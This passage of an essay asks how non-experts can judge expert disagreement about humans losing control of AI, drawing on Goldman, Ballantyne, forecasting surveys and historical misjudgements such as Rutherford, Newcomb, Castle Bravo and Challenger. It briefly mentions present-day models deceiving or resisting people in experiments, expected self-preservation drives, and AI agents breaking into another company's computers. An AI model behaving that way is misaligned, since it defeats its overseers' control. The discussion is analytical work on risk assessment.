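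Some professions meet these conditions much better than others. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argues that researchers reached opposite conclusions about experts because they studied different kinds of task. Experts did well in astronomy, chess, livestock judging, accounting and insurance analysis, and badly in stockbroking, clinical psychology, personnel selection and intelligence analysis. They tend to be better at judging things that stay the same than at judging behaviour.

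By these standards, loss of control is an extremely hard subject. It concerns the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet, and no expert has yet learned whether a prediction about it was right. The question is also partly political, because it depends on what governments and companies do, and Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political events close to unpredictable.

Their conditions apply to intuition, but an expert may have better grounds for a prediction. Astronomers can predict an eclipse that will happen only once, because they can calculate it from a well-tested theory. No comparable theory covers advanced AI, but an expert can still give reasons that others can examine. The conditions matter mainly when an expert gives none. "I have worked in this field for forty years and it won't happen" and "I work at a leading laboratory and I am terrified" both deserve little more weight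 than the speaker's hunch about a distant election.

### What each group has had the chance to learn

Most professionals are good at only some parts of their work. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. Auditors judge accounts receivable well but may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. An expert who has earned confidence in one task may wrongly carry that confidence over to another, and neither the expert nor the audience can easily tell where the skill ends.

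The main groups in this dispute all have real skills, but each has learned about a different part of the problem.

| Group | Gets quick, clear feedback on | Gets little or no feedback on |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Whether a new method trains well and scores better on a test | How much more capable systems would behave, and how society would respond |
| Safety researchers | Whether a present-day model deceives or resists people in an experiment | Whether it would do so outside the experiment, or succeed |
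| Generalist forecasters | Whether events of the next few months or years happen as they predicted | Events that are decades away or have no precedent |

Machine-learning researchers get quick feedback on their experiments, so they are worth listening to on whether a method is yielding smaller gains, although that feedback helps them predict the next experiment better than the next decade. Safety researchers know most about how models misbehave today. But they look for misbehaviour, and often design situations to provoke it, so it may seem more typical to them than it is. Forecasters are practised at turning vague worries into probabilities, but their scores come from questions that could be settled soon afterwards.

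Ball complains that journalists assumed the people making AI "surely know best" about its dangers. The excitement he describes began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball has a good point, because knowing how to build a model doesn't necessarily mean knowing how dangerous it is. The same applies to LeCun, who has built more models than Coxon, and to Huang, who sells the chips they run on.

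### A question that belongs to several fields

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses Pauling as its main example of experts who judge questions in a field where they lack either the evidence or the skill to interpret it.

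Trespassing is harder to notice when a question belongs to several fields than when a chemist prescribes vitamins. Explaining why the dinosaurs died out, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized, and points out that a specialist who answers one alone will usually be trespassing on another field.

Judging whether humans could lose control of AI takes expertise from several fields. Machine learning can help to show what goals a trained system might have. Whether the system could break into other machines and survive there is a question for security specialists, whether it could make a weapon is one for biologists and engineers, and how firms and governments would react is one for economists and political scientists. A machine-learning researcher who says that governments would step in before things got serious is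 speaking outside their expertise, and so is a safety researcher who says that an AI could easily spread a pathogen. Coxon had inside knowledge of two AI companies but faced the same difficulty. Gulf News quotes him as writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity.

If trespassing on other fields disqualified people, nobody could speak about loss of control. Ballantyne objects much less to investigating another field's questions than to holding confident opinions about them. Vermeer's team at RAND, for instance, was investigating when it tried to refute its own starting hypothesis. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have allowed, but only if they know how to defer and to whom. It is therefore a good sign when sceptics can name the virologists or security specialists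 whose work their confidence is based on.

Ballantyne's argument undermines certainty that the risk is zero, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. Someone who lacks the expertise to put the risk at 0.1% with confidence may also lack the expertise to put it at 50%.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how people who can't judge a technical question themselves could have good reason to believe one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence they might use: each side's arguments, how many other experts agree, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

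Credentials don't help an outsider decide which experts to trust when both sides have them. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because an outsider can often check a prediction that only an expert could have made. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. Waiting to see who was right about loss of control would defeat the purpose of asking, so an outsider can only check the experts' predictions about related things, such as how fast AI improves.

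Even a reader who can't follow all of the arguments can use them to judge the experts. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows the subject better. For example, a reader can see without any mathematics that Russell had an answer to Zador's force field. Goldman warns against confusing this ability to answer objections with quickness or polish, which people can acquire by practicing debate.

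Counting how many experts agree can mislead, because some may only be repeating others. Suppose you think a safeguard is equally likely to work or not, and that a certain kind of expert is three times as likely to endorse it if it works as if it doesn't. That factor of three is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. One endorsement raises your probability that the safeguard works from 50% to 75%. An endorsement from a second expert who investigated independently raises it to 90%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, your probability should stay at 75%, even if a hundred more experts do the same.

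Goldman shows that when one expert follows another, the follower's opinion can be worthless as extra evidence even if the follower sometimes disagrees. It adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. One possible exception is a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow, because the choice is then evidence too. But the principle holds whenever people adopt a view simply because their colleagues hold it.

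Many experts on both sides probably took their view of loss of control from others instead of investigating it themselves. Safety researchers often read the same few books and meet at the same fellowships, while a machine-learning researcher who has never studied the question may be repeating what a famous colleague said. Thousands of survey answers therefore provide much less evidence than thousands of independent investigations would. Nobody knows how much less, so an outsider can learn very little from a 60% to 40% majority among experts.

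### Whether sceptics simply do not know the arguments

Concerned experts often suspect that sceptics have never looked at the case for worrying. Field tested this by asking 111 survey respondents how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. Those who knew "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

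People have often misread one of his figures, partly because his abstract misstates it. The abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to his results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so must have known a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and more if some of the 63% recognised the name. The figures still show that most respondents knew little about a central idea in the debate.

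The link between familiarity and concern is weak. Field reports a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity and thinking the risks overstated, which means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some of his comparisons show larger differences, but one of these rests on only about 26 people who were familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. About four of them (15%) agreed that we can always turn AI off, against 41% of the other respondents.

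Safety researchers may have produced much of the correlation. Judging from the percentages and averages that Field reports, there were only seven or eight of them. They knew the vocabulary, and they rejected the claim that the risks are overstated far more firmly than anyone else. Even so few people can create a correlation of this size when familiarity with the vocabulary makes no difference among the other hundred. Repeating the calculation without the safety researchers would show whether that happened here.

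Even a solid correlation would not show what caused it. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it, and few researchers study the literature of a field they think is mistaken. Field also acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer his survey, or sceptics less likely. If the sceptics who did answer were unusually curious, the typical sceptic may have read even less than the survey suggests.

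Knowing the term is also different from understanding the idea. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation, so some of them must have accepted much of the idea without knowing its name. Field found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning. A sceptic could use that result to argue that people fear AI because they don't know how it works, but that argument would be just as weak.

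If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, information ought to reduce it, but the short texts that Field gave his respondents had no significant effect. This is only slight evidence against his explanation, because each text took under five minutes to read and few people read each one. Since 87 people reached the last part of the survey, only about 22 can have read each text and answered the later questions. With groups of that size, a large change in opinion would show up, but a modest one could easily be missed. The AI Impacts survey of 2023 is stronger evidence against Field's explanation, because researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median chance of catastrophe as everyone else.

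### What happened when sceptics studied the case for eight weeks

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a much more demanding test, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They had 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts work together to find out why they disagreed, a method they call adversarial collaboration. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All 11 concerned experts were specialists recommended by staff at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

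Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and revised their forecasts of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
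|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median chance of a severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Median year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each group's median moved towards the other's by a fifth of its starting value, which left the medians different by a factor of more than 160. Even this shift overstates how much the groups persuaded each other. Of the six concerned experts who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

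Unfamiliarity can't explain why these sceptics remained sceptical. They put in more than twice as many hours as their opponents, and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. But the sceptics were mostly professional-standard forecasters whom the organisers had chosen because they strongly disagreed with the other group. A machine-learning professor who has never read a paper on AI safety might react quite differently to 80 hours of study.

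The groups also agreed about the technology more than one might expect. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human performance at more than 95% of economically important intellectual work. But they disagreed about how soon AI would be far ahead of people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. This was in 2023, so neither group had seen AI agents break into another company's computers.

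These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity would be extraordinary. The concerned experts started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on most continents, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be just as dangerous to us. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps, while the sceptics thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future and wanted real demonstrations. Events in the next few years would not settle these differences. Learning the answer to even one of the best short-term questions the groups could find would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between them.

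The two groups almost agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned experts 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very unhappy. These outcomes include deliberate misuse, so the figures don't measure loss of control. The last row of the table comes closer. It covers when AI would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023, which the median sceptic expected to happen eventually. This might not be a disaster, and people might choose it, but someone who expects it can't be relying on the belief that humans will always be in charge.

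These sceptics thought a total catastrophe this century very unlikely, but some of them still considered the risk alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The 0.12% figure alone therefore doesn't show how concerned some of them were.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. They think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. That may be sensible, but it means that opinions within each camp depend partly on one another, so the number of experts who hold a view is an unreliable guide to whether it is right.

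### What a motive shows

Many people suspect that experts say what suits them. Guerrero-Saade told Gulf News that the leading AI companies find doomsday arguments tempting because they help to recruit "certain types of folks". He works for a cybersecurity company, but he also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he knows something about the culture he describes. Ball goes further, arguing that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so clever.

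AI companies may exploit the fear of AI, but the warnings predate them. Turing worried about thinking machines in 1951, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Sceptics have interests too, and most kinds of interest can push an expert in either direction.

| Interest | How it could encourage dismissal | How it could encourage alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | People who build or sell AI would lose if governments stopped its development | Safety researchers have jobs because somebody takes the risk seriously |
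| Funding | Customers and investors may avoid a dangerous product | A dangerous product sounds powerful, and some donors pay for work on extinction |
| Recruitment | Engineers may not want to work on something that could kill people | Others want to work on the most important technology in history |
| Regulation | Strict rules would raise costs and delay products | Large companies can afford rules that would shut out smaller rivals |
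| Reputation | A critic of current methods would look foolish if they proved dangerously capable | Someone famous for predicting disaster would look foolish if none came |

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Sponsorship may have biased the researchers, or the companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising. In either case, a company-sponsored report that finds nothing wrong with a drug is weak evidence in the drug's favour, because nearly all such reports find nothing wrong. This doesn't mean that the drug is ineffective, since most of the non-profit reports were not unfavourable either.

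Jensen Huang has said there is virtually no chance of extinction by 2030. Nvidia would lose a great deal if governments restricted AI, so he might well say this whether or not it was true. If so, his statement should not change a listener's estimate of the risk in either direction, though he may still be right.

Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence, but they are often hard to identify. When an AI company warns that its product could be catastrophic, the warning might attract investors, or it might attract regulators and lawsuits. A critic who calls every warning hype and every reassurance a cover-up will never learn anything from what companies say. It helps to look at what the speaker gave up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. After that, neither was promoting an employer's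 product, although both could still gain attention. Leaving a job shows that someone is sincere without showing that they are right.

Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, because outsiders can't detect them by comparing one expert with another. A research community that competes for money may habitually exaggerate its evidence. That could apply equally to safety research and to machine-learning research that promises great benefits. Field's fellowship paid for his study and supplied most of its safety researchers, and such a programme would welcome his conclusion that sceptics need to learn more about AI safety. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration and helped choose its concerned group. But the published result hardly makes that group look good, since its forecasts fell while the sceptics' barely changed.

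An expert's motives matter only for claims we have to take on trust. Anyone can check the arithmetic of Russell's robot, and a financial interest on Russell's part wouldn't change the result. But outsiders mostly depend on AI companies to tell them what unreleased systems have done. Even the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI to give them access.

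## Historical cases of experts saying it cannot happen

Goldman thought that an expert's track record may be the best evidence an outsider can have about them. Nobody has a track record on loss of control, but scientists and engineers have often said that something could not or would not happen, and in many of those cases we now know whether they were right. Their reasons help show which of today's dismissals deserve respect.

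### Rutherford, Szilard and atomic power

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a British Association meeting on 11 September 1933. The Times reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine" (report reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011).

Rutherford had a good reason for his remark. The physicists he was discussing split atoms by firing protons at them. A proton that hit a nucleus could release much more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed. If, to use invented figures, one proton in ten million hit and each hit released 100 times the energy of one proton, the experimenter would get back 1/100,000 of the energy in the beam. Rutherford's remark is certainly true of a single reaction, as Europhysics News (2011) points out.

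Rutherford's argument assumed that experimenters must supply a projectile for every atom they split. That assumption fails if one reaction can set off the next. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had left Germany that spring, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that the answer came to him as he crossed a street. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of the two could split another atom. One neutron would lead to two, then four, and after 80 doublings to more than a million billion billion.

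Rutherford's meaning is disputed. The Times reported him as talking about "these processes", and another newspaper reported that he limited the remark to "the means at present at our disposal". Both of those claims were correct. But a 1939 biography, which Szilard's editors quote, reports him as saying that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release the energy and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would unleash the energy before they had learned to live in peace, which fits Jenkin's theory but doesn't prove it. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford did not make the most famous mistake in this literature, but his remark still misled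 anyone who took it at face value.

Szilard was also less clearly right than the usual story suggests. His first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium, which looked unstable only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. The historian who writes the blog Nuclear Secrecy went through Szilard's 1934 patent and found that the device would not have worked, partly because it needed clumps of neutrons that nobody had observed. A reader replied that Rutherford himself had proposed such clumps in 1920. The historian thinks it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard as something of a crank at the time. On 21 December 1938 Szilard gave up and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium with neutrons. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw uranium give off the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs, and in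 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started one.

The physicists who doubted Szilard's mechanism were right about it, but the outcome came about through a different one. The same could happen with loss of control, since a sceptic who shows that the paper-clip story is absurd has refuted only that story. However, nobody in 1934 could have known which of many half-worked-out ideas a later discovery would make workable, and most such ideas never become workable.

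Experts concerned about AI often cite Fermi's reaction to Szilard's warning in early 1939. Fermi said "Nuts!", then explained that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. Isidor Rabi, a colleague, answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, whereas Szilard thought it meant taking precautions as if it were certain. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells the episode as part of the argument about AI, going almost straight from the street crossing to Fermi's 10%. It leaves out the five years in between, which matter because Fermi was responding to experimental evidence of fission that Szilard's earlier listeners did not have.

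### Newcomb and the flying machine

In September 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of America's best-known scientists, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a flying machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force".

Newcomb's main argument was geometrical. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

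The geometry is right, but lift also increases with the square of speed, so the larger machine can carry the doubled load by flying about 1.4 times as fast. That takes roughly 11 times the power for eight times the weight, so it needs a better engine, and petrol engines were improving quickly. Newcomb also expected a machine's stiffness to come from its material. He wished for a metal so rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. The Wright brothers instead made their aircraft stiff through its structure, bracing two wings of wood and cloth with wires.

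Some of the evidence against Newcomb already existed. In 1896 Samuel Langley had flown a steam-powered model weighing more than ten kilograms for about a kilometre. In October 1903 Newcomb asked how a pilot could ever stop, since a machine that lost its speed would fall "a dead mass" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). But Otto Lilienthal had already made about two thousand glider flights in the 1890s and landed nearly all of them safely. The Wrights made their first powered flight eight weeks after Newcomb's question.

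Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* reports finding no source for the line most often attributed to him, that flight by heavy machines is "utterly impossible". In 1901 he declined to answer yes or no, and mentioned philosophers who had called things impossible that later happened. But in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, he thought his argument proved that nobody could build a practical long-distance flying machine from "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force". Even if he was right about everything then known, his argument could not show what engineers might learn next.

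In the same 1901 article, he mocked a government-funded attempt to make rain in Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky, and he was right. A reader could not have told from his tone and credentials which of the two dismissals would prove wrong.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and the actual yield as 15. The usual explanation, a version of which appears in Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, is that the designers underestimated the lithium fuel's contribution. Many accounts say they had treated one isotope, lithium-7, as inert.

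In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024), the Los Alamos scientists Bates and Chadwick call this explanation false. Modern computer models of the explosion show that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, independently got similar results. Physicists had indeed not properly measured how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel, and their estimate rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But Bates and Chadwick suspect that the error in the predicted yield arose because the early calculations misrepresented how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say that nobody may ever fully understand it. Even insiders had repeated the lithium explanation for decades, so accounts of why experts were wrong need checking too.

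*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) explains that the designers had told the organisers of the test that a yield of 15 megatons was possible, though unlikely. The error that hurt people was the organisers' belief that dangerous fallout would not reach the inhabited islands more than 100 miles away.

The organisers had calculated this and added safety margins. After a similar explosion in 1952, investigators could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris, apparently because the rest had stayed high in the stratosphere. The organisers did not treat this explanation as proven, but they assumed that debris from such a height would take more than 12 hours to fall and would by then be too weak and scattered to do harm. Harold Plank, who had directed the sampling aircraft in 1952, reported that some fallout might have come from the top of that cloud, but before Bravo this seemed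 mainly of academic interest.

Their calculation used a column of debris 15 miles wide that ended where the stratosphere begins. The real cloud spread out above that level to a width of about 100 miles. Within five hours it was dropping fallout on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, in grains up to half a millimetre across, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The safety margins were no help because they applied to a model that left out the main source of the fallout. The unexpected yield made matters worse but was not the cause. A 7-megaton test that April produced a cloud almost as high, and Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that Bravo would have contaminated the islands even at its predicted yield. (Kunkle works at Los Alamos and Ristvet for a US defence agency, so neither is a disinterested judge of the organisers.)

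### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

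NASA managers considered the risk of a shuttle accident negligible, though not zero. They argued partly that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A safety officer had counted past launches and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate for such rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

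Managers also took each safe return as evidence that the known faults were harmless. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times that deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

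Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it retired the fleet in 2011. If the true risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

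An organisation learns from small incidents only if it treats them as faults. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA treated them as proof that the design could cope. Narayanan and Kapoor take comfort from the idea that small AI incidents will come before large ones, but AI developers could make the same mistake as NASA.

### Dismissals that held

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might make nearby nitrogen fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this would not happen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the case against it in Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

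"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, compared the energy that burning nitrogen would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured the fusion rate at the temperatures involved, so the report assumed a rate close to the highest possible. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, and it occurred only at temperatures far beyond anything a bomb of the time could produce. The argument therefore ruled out a self-sustaining fire, however it started. The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

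Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, feared it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists first answered that it probably could not make black holes, and that any it made should evaporate at once. Both answers relied on untested theory, so Giddings and Mangano (2008) asked what would happen if both were wrong.

For billions of years, cosmic rays have struck the Earth with as much energy as collisions in the Large Hadron Collider without destroying it. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, whereas one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones. Astronomers can see such stars that are more than a billion years old. If tiny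 black holes could destroy a planet quickly enough to matter, they should have destroyed those stars already. The collider has run at high energy since 2010 without incident.

Cold fusion is a case of sceptics rejecting a hopeful claim. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. They had measured more heat than chemistry could explain. Physicists pointed out that ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen gives off about a trillion neutrons per second for each watt of heat, enough to endanger everyone in the room. The pair had reported many millions of times fewer. Several leading laboratories tried to reproduce the heat and failed. In 2019 a team funded by Google reported that it had also found no evidence of the effect after several years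 of trying.

The missing neutrons ruled out only the kinds of fusion that physicists knew, and believers in cold fusion replied that palladium might allow another kind. That reply is logically sound. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power failed for a similar reason, since he considered only the nuclear reactions known at the time, and fission was discovered later. But in 37 years nobody has produced an experiment that demonstrates a new kind of fusion in palladium.

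### Alarms that failed

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency measures anyone took. Famines in that decade killed millions, far fewer than he predicted, and world food production grew faster than population.

Ehrlich was right that population would grow quickly, but he wrongly assumed that farmers could not keep up. New varieties of wheat had already reached India and Pakistan when he wrote *The Population Bomb*, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The book cannot be defended, as failed alarms sometimes are, by saying that it prompted the action that averted the disaster. The new wheat came before the book, and Ehrlich had said that no such effort could succeed.

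Sceptics of flight could not see how a machine would fly, and wrongly concluded that none would. Ehrlich made the same kind of mistake about whether India could feed itself. Concerned experts risk making it too when they argue that nobody will align a superintelligent AI because nobody yet knows how.

The planning for Castle Bravo included another false alarm. In 1953 a naval weather officer, Commander Pate, suggested that large nuclear explosions might trigger typhoons. Alvin Graves, the scientific director of the tests, doubted the report and said in a radio interview that matching a moderate hurricane would take about a thousand atomic bombs a minute. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, a study of the 1954 tests found more high cloud but no self-sustaining storms. Pate was also one of the strongest advocates of the theory that debris would stay safely in the stratosphere. Because he was too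 alarmed about the weather but not alarmed enough about fallout, knowing his general temperament would not have helped anyone decide which warning to heed.

### Clarke's two kinds of failure

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave the best-known explanation of why experts wrongly dismiss possibilities, describing two kinds of failure. In a failure of nerve, an expert has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the crucial facts are still unknown, and the expert does not allow for their discovery.

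Newcomb was one of Clarke's own examples of a failure of nerve, and the label mostly fits, since gliders and powered models had already flown. It fits Challenger better, because the managers had the count of failed rockets and the damaged rings in front of them, although they may have lacked candour more than courage. Rutherford's remark was a failure of imagination if he meant "never", because nobody discovered fission until five years later, but it was not a failure if he meant "with present methods". Bravo falls between a failure of nerve and a failure of imagination. The organisers did not know how such a cloud would behave, but Plank had given them a hint.

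Clarke's scheme can classify an expert's doubts only after the outcome is known. Before anyone had flown, Newcomb's doubts about flying and his doubts about making rain with dynamite would have looked equally timid. A believer in cold fusion can accuse physicists of a failure of imagination today, and no one can prove the accusation wrong. The scheme is more useful as a source of questions for living experts, such as whether anyone has already demonstrated part of what they deny, what discovery would prove them wrong, and how much that discovery would surprise them.

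### Calculations and missing methods

When an expert says something cannot happen, it matters more whether the argument covers every way it could happen than whether it rests on a calculation or on "nobody knows how". Rutherford, Newcomb and the organisers of Bravo were all wrong, even though they could point to sound arithmetic.

| Denied outcome | Main ground | Did it cover every route? | Result |
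|---|---|---|---|
| Useful atomic power | Energy balance of proton beams | No, it left out chain reactions | Failed, if he meant "never" |
| Passenger-carrying aeroplane | Scaling law and known materials | No, it left out speed and bracing | Failed |
| Fallout on inhabited islands | Model of the bomb's cloud | No, it left out heavy debris from the top | Failed |
| Loss of a shuttle | Earlier safe flights | No, it left out worse damage | Failed |
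| Burning atmosphere | Upper limit on energy gained | Yes, at any temperature | Held |
| Planet-eating black hole | Survival of dense old stars | Nearly all | Held |
| Cold fusion | Missing neutrons, failed repetitions | Only known kinds of fusion | Held so far |
| Typhoons caused by bombs | Comparison of energies | No, a small trigger might be enough | Held |

The arguments about the atmosphere and the collider each set a limit that applied however the disaster might begin. They ruled out disaster even under assumptions that favoured it. Other physicists could also check them, rather than having to trust someone's intuition. A checked calculation can still contain a mistake, and later sections discuss how much probability to allow for that.

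The typhoon case shows that an incomplete argument can reach a true conclusion. In 1955 the meteorologist B. J. Mason called it "inconceivable" that a few explosions could affect the weather, because he thought the atmosphere was too stable for small disturbances to grow quickly. Within a decade, Edward Lorenz's work on chaos had made that reason look much weaker, although the bombs had caused no typhoons.

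Nobody has established a limit of this kind for loss of control. The RAND study of extinction comes closest, but its calculations set limits on one weapon at a time, and the team could not rule out every route. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors has the same weakness as Newcomb's scaling law. The mathematics is valid, but the conclusion depends on an added assumption, in this case that a model cannot undo its errors. Das says he has not seen a compelling account of how a disaster would happen, which means that he knows of no method. That is some evidence that no method exists, and it would be stronger if many capable people had tried hard to find one.

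### Why famous mistakes give no error rate

Eight or nine cases can suggest what to look for in an argument, but they can't show how often experts are wrong. A longer list couldn't either, unless we also knew how many dismissals experts made in total. Suppose a book describes ten confident dismissals that failed. If experts of that period made only 20 such dismissals, half of them failed, and nobody should trust the next one. If they made 10,000, one in a thousand failed, and the next one can probably be trusted.

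The 10,000 would also be very hard to find. Newspapers reprint Rutherford's "moonshine" remark because atomic power arrived, but nobody collects the thousands of letters in which physicists correctly told inventors that their perpetual-motion machines would not work. Lists of failed prophecies of doom have the same defect, so a sceptic can't get an error rate from Ehrlich's famines any more than a concerned expert can from Rutherford's remark. Newcomb recognised half of this problem in a 1901 article that was wrong about aeroplanes. He correctly wrote that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference.

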